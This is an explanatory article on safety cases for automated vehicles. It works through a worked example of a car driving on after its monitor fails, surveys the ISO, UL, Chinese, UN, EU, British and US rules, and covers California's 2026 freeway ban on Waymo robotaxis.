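A vehicle can also widen its safety margins gradually as its perception system becomes less certain. Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a safety filter that does this and so avoids a sudden switch between normal driving and an emergency stop. But a learned system can have high confidence in a wrong output, and the margin is then too small.

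Comparing sensors would probably reveal the misaligned radar from the car park collision. If the radar points three degrees off its axis, it places a car 50 m ahead about 2.6 m to one side, which is most of a lane. A camera would place that car correctly, and the two sensors would disagree by the same angle on every vehicle they both tracked. The software could slow the automated vehicle to a speed that is safe under either reading, even before it could determine which sensor was wrong.

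## What must developers prove to regulators?

Whether a car should keep driving after its monitor fails depends on how reliable its learned controller is and whether the same fault has also damaged the controller. The developer must gather evidence on both points before the car goes into service, and usually presents it in a safety case. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

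A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Mileage is only evidence, so a developer with a million crash-free miles in Phoenix still has to argue why they are relevant to a car in Boston in January. The industry news site Global China EV notes that China's new standard requires this kind of argument rather than a count of test miles or cities covered.

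### A short safety case for a car without its monitor

Suppose a driverless car's monitor stops working during a trip, and the developer wants the car to drive to a parking place instead of stopping in traffic. The developer claims that each monitor failure has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leading to harm. This claim applies only if the car drives for no more than six more minutes, at up to 50 km/h, on dry roads in daylight, and never on a motorway.

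| What the developer must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects that its monitor has failed | Engineers injected 3,000 faults, and the car detected all of them |
| The car obeys the limits and parks in time | Verified software for the limits, and track tests of parking |
| Within the limits, the controller alone makes at most one hazardous error per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours without such an error, with the monitor recording but unable to intervene |
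| The fault has not damaged the controller as well | Separate computers and power supplies, and an analysis of shared causes |

The evidence doesn't support the claim, though it looks thorough. With a sound controller, six minutes of driving carries a one-in-a-million risk, which is all the risk allowed.

Undetected monitor failures add the same amount again. The 3,000 injected faults show, with 95% confidence, that the car misses at most one monitor failure in 1,000. After a missed failure, the six-minute limit never starts. If a workshop checks the monitor every 200 hours, the car then drives without a working monitor for 100 hours on average, which adds 0.001 × 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

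The weakest part of the developer's argument is the claim that the controller is undamaged when the monitor fails. Suppose one monitor failure in 1,000 also damages the controller, which then makes an average of one hazardous error an hour. The chance of an error within six minutes is about 9.5%, so shared damage adds 0.001 × 0.095, or about 10⁻⁴, to the risk per monitor failure. This is a hundred times the risk the developer claimed, and further testing of undamaged controllers would not reduce it. To show by testing alone that shared damage occurs in at most one monitor failure in 100,000, the developer would have to observe about 300,000 monitor failures with no such damage.

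Changing the design so that the car tests its controller as soon as the monitor fails would help more. The car could run the controller on recorded scenes with known correct answers, and stop at once if its answers were wrong. If this test found 99% of the damage, and the developer also cut the drive to two minutes and checked the monitor every 20 hours, the total would fall to about 0.8 in a million, ignoring the risk of stopping. The safety case would then support its claim, provided that the developer also had evidence for the 99% figure.

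### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, covers failure of the monitor. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could control it. For the most demanding class, the standard's targets include fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and safety mechanisms that cover at least 90% of potentially latent faults. The six-minute limit is an "emergency operation tolerance time interval", the standard's term for how long a vehicle can operate in an emergency mode without unreasonable risk. But that time depends on how often the controller errs when nothing is broken, and ISO 26262 does not cover such errors.

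ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses harm from a system that works as designed but performs too poorly for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to detect a lorry in low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. They must also set and justify their own criterion for how much risk may remain.

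Developers who apply the two standards separately can miss controller errors that occur during a monitor fault. One team may analyse monitor faults assuming the controller drives well, while another analyses the controller's weaknesses assuming the monitor works. A developer who wants the car to keep driving without the monitor should repeat the ISO 21448 analysis for that condition, because errors that the monitor used to catch now reach the brakes and steering.

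ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers the selection and quality of training data, and the safety requirements, testing and in-service monitoring of learned components. Its coverage of data helps with the third row of the table, because it makes the developer ask whether the data represent the restricted conditions. It gives no general threshold for when a network is safe enough, and neural-network verification can't yet provide the missing proof for camera-driven cars.

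Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for constructing a safety argument. AMLAS (2021) applies to a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage has a template argument. The safety requirements come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. If that analysis assumed a working monitor, the AMLAS argument depends on the same assumption, even if the developer follows the method carefully.

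SACE (2022), York's method for a whole autonomous system, is better suited to dealing with a failed monitor. Two of its eight stages cover managing hazardous failures and operating outside the intended context. A developer could use SACE to derive stricter requirements for the controller during the six minutes, then use AMLAS to argue that the controller meets them. York's methods organise this reasoning but can't provide the probability that one fault damages both computers.

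UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists topics the case must address, including faults and degraded modes, and calls for independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show when a claim is no longer true. In the example, the developer could count how many monitor failures also affected the controller. One such case in the first hundred failures would cast doubt on an assumed rate of one in 1,000. UL 4600 leaves the developer to define and defend an acceptable level of risk.

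### Binding rules as of November 2026

These standards and methods are voluntary unless a law or regulator adopts them. Binding rules differ most in who examines the evidence before a vehicle enters service.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Who examines the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| China | GB 44721-2026, effective July 2027 | Regulators, with third-party tests |
| Countries applying the new UN regulation | UN Regulation No. 185, adopted June 2026 | The authority that grants approval |
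| European Union | Its own approval rules, since 2022 | A member state's approval authority |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in effect | The government |
| United States (federal) | General vehicle standards | The manufacturer |
| California | State testing and deployment permits | The Department of Motor Vehicles |

### China's mandatory standard

China approved its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems on 30 July 2026 and released it on 4 August. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European standards project in China, describes three checks. Authorities review the company's ability to manage safety, they audit its safety case, and third parties test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

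Carmakers must submit the safety case before they launch a model. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies what the safety case must contain, including the system's architecture, the risks the company has identified and its measures against them. Regulators may also review the company's safety management periodically after launch.

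A Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to perform the driving task, according to Global China EV. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, by the law firm Sidley, examines an AI-generated translation of the spring 2026 draft. The draft let remote staff help with situations the system could not handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. Remote staff could therefore still help a car at a confusing junction, but a developer could not justify a weak controller by having them do the driving.

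The draft also included requirements for monitoring communications and managing the exchange of information with remote assistants. To make a convincing safety case, developers would also have to show that the car can reach a safe place without help, because detecting a lost connection doesn't by itself make the car safe.

The fallback rule is stricter about where a vehicle should stop than the usual definition of a minimal risk condition. In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026), Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explains that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 vehicle must not depend on a driver inside, and it should aim for a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which he calls a higher requirement. Stopping in a traffic lane meets neither aim, but a steering fault may make both impossible. The developer then has to justify stopping in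 the lane as the least dangerous option left.

Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver can take over. They must check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt, and watch for at least two signs of inattention, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. Each assessment may last up to 30 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h covers 833 m in that time. The Uber operator in Tempe looked down for up to 26.5 seconds at a time, which would fit within one assessment period.

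Sidley's main objection was that the draft was vague. The draft used words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" without defining them, which gave the approving authorities wide discretion. It had few numerical requirements, and most of them applied to Level 3, including speed limits based on how far the car can detect obstacles and how hard it can brake. The Level 4 requirements were shorter and more general, even though a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on.

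Local rules can be more specific. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles. This online guide was compiled with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Shanghai requires companies to dispatch staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. It also requires one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for up to three vehicles with approval. Waymo has about one agent for every 43 cars, but its agents don't watch individual cars.

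According to the same guide, a draft revision of China's road traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated function was active. A company claiming that something else caused the violation would have to prove it.

### The UN regulation, Europe, Britain and the United States

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel versions because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The treaty behind it gives governments six months to object, so it could not take effect before the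 end of December 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that first have to write the rules into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards over the coming years.

Both versions require a safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to the same source's summary of the technical regulation, manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that it can safely perform the entire driving task. The rules set no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach (Sidley's *A New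 Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

What developers must prove about degraded operation will depend heavily on how authorities interpret this text. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that covers normal, critical and failure situations but creates no new obligations. In November 2026, China, the European Union, Japan, the United States and three other governments asked for a mandate to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

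The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which originally covered models built in small series. The system must respond to its own faults and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can't continue. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety documentation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant facts. The government plans to bring the system fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

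The United States has no national safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. Federal law requires those standards to be objective and specific, and a safety case fits that requirement poorly because an official has to judge it. Sidley reports that NHTSA's administrator wants "truly objective performance requirements" for automated vehicles. The American representative at the UN announced plans to publish the draft technical regulation for public comment. Until a federal standard exists, a manufacturer that sells a driverless car in the US doesn't have to show the federal government a safety case for driving without a monitor.

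### California takes Waymo off the freeways

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. On 21 November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records. Less than a year later the DMV removed every freeway in the state from that domain.

Waymo identified at least 13 cases in which its cars had driven into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. According to The American Bazaar (2026), NHTSA gave two possible causes: the software could fail to detect the closure signs, or it could prioritize avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. This was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

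After freeway service resumed, the problem returned. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports both incidents and the DMV's finding that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

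The California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. To have the new restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

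Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that its service was still operating safely on surface streets, with more than half a million trips a week. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order did not require, and said it was working with state officials to resume freeway service. The absence of collisions matters, but a few harmless entries into closed lanes are weak evidence that the next will be harmless, and workers may be on foot in those lanes.

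The incidents could happen without any part of the cars breaking, so they belong with the performance problems in ISO 21448. Remote assistance was available, but a car that does not recognise a closure would not request it. Under the DMV's restriction, Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, which in effect limits freeway driving to cars with a person ready to intervene as a backup.

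The DMV has not published how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders cannot calculate how often Waymo's cars miss a closure, because the number they handled correctly is not public. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters in a row with the corrected software. Those encounters would also have to include closures unlike those behind the June recall, since a correction fitted to the earlier cases may fail on a new arrangement of cones and signs.

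California officials can also narrow the domain for a few hours. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new rules that let emergency officials direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes and require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Both rules should help in an ordinary emergency, but they depend on working communications and enough staff, and a blackout like the one in San Francisco can strain both.

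### Do developers mark their own work?

Critics object that a safety case lets a company choose the claim, select the evidence and write the argument for its own product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in 2011 that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion, and that they would search differently if they were looking for ways it could kill someone.

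A recent safety case did not prevent the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Fuel caught fire after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left many hazards unresolved. An independent adviser had also taken part, so outside review alone was not enough to correct these failures.

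The industry also helps write the rules. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists 18 vehicle manufacturers and a subsidiary of Baidu, whose robotaxis had stopped in Wuhan, among the main organisations that drafted China's standard. These companies know the technology, and committees would struggle without them. But they have an interest in words such as "appropriate", which they can interpret in their own favour.

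Defenders of safety cases reply that only developers know enough to write the first draft. A regulator can specify a test in which a car must brake for a dummy pedestrian, but it can't list every way a particular monitor and controller might fail together. Developers can also tune a learned controller to a published test. Objective tests, which the United States prefers, would prevent some self-serving arguments, but a car could pass them all with its monitor working and never be tested without it.

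This reply justifies having the developer write the safety case, but not letting the developer alone decide whether it is good enough. China's third-party tests and Britain's criminal penalties both address the risk of relying on the developer's judgment, though neither guarantees that whoever reviews the case will be sceptical. Under the UN regulation, the authority that grants approval will be the main examiner of the safety case. When Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft also belonged to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle, the British representative said they did not. A lenient approval authority could therefore affect road safety in many countries.

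Waymo's experience in California supports the critics in one respect, because corrections after the May incidents did not prevent those in November. It also shows the value of a regulator that can withdraw permission when events contradict a claim. The DMV will still depend largely on evidence from Waymo, but it could choose some tests itself, such as tests on construction layouts that Waymo's engineers have not seen.

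An assessor could treat the failed monitor the same way. The developer's table would show 3,000 detected faults and 300,000 hours without a hazardous error. A better check than reading the table would be to choose the faults without telling the developer, inject them while the car drives on a track, and record whether the controller's commands change too.
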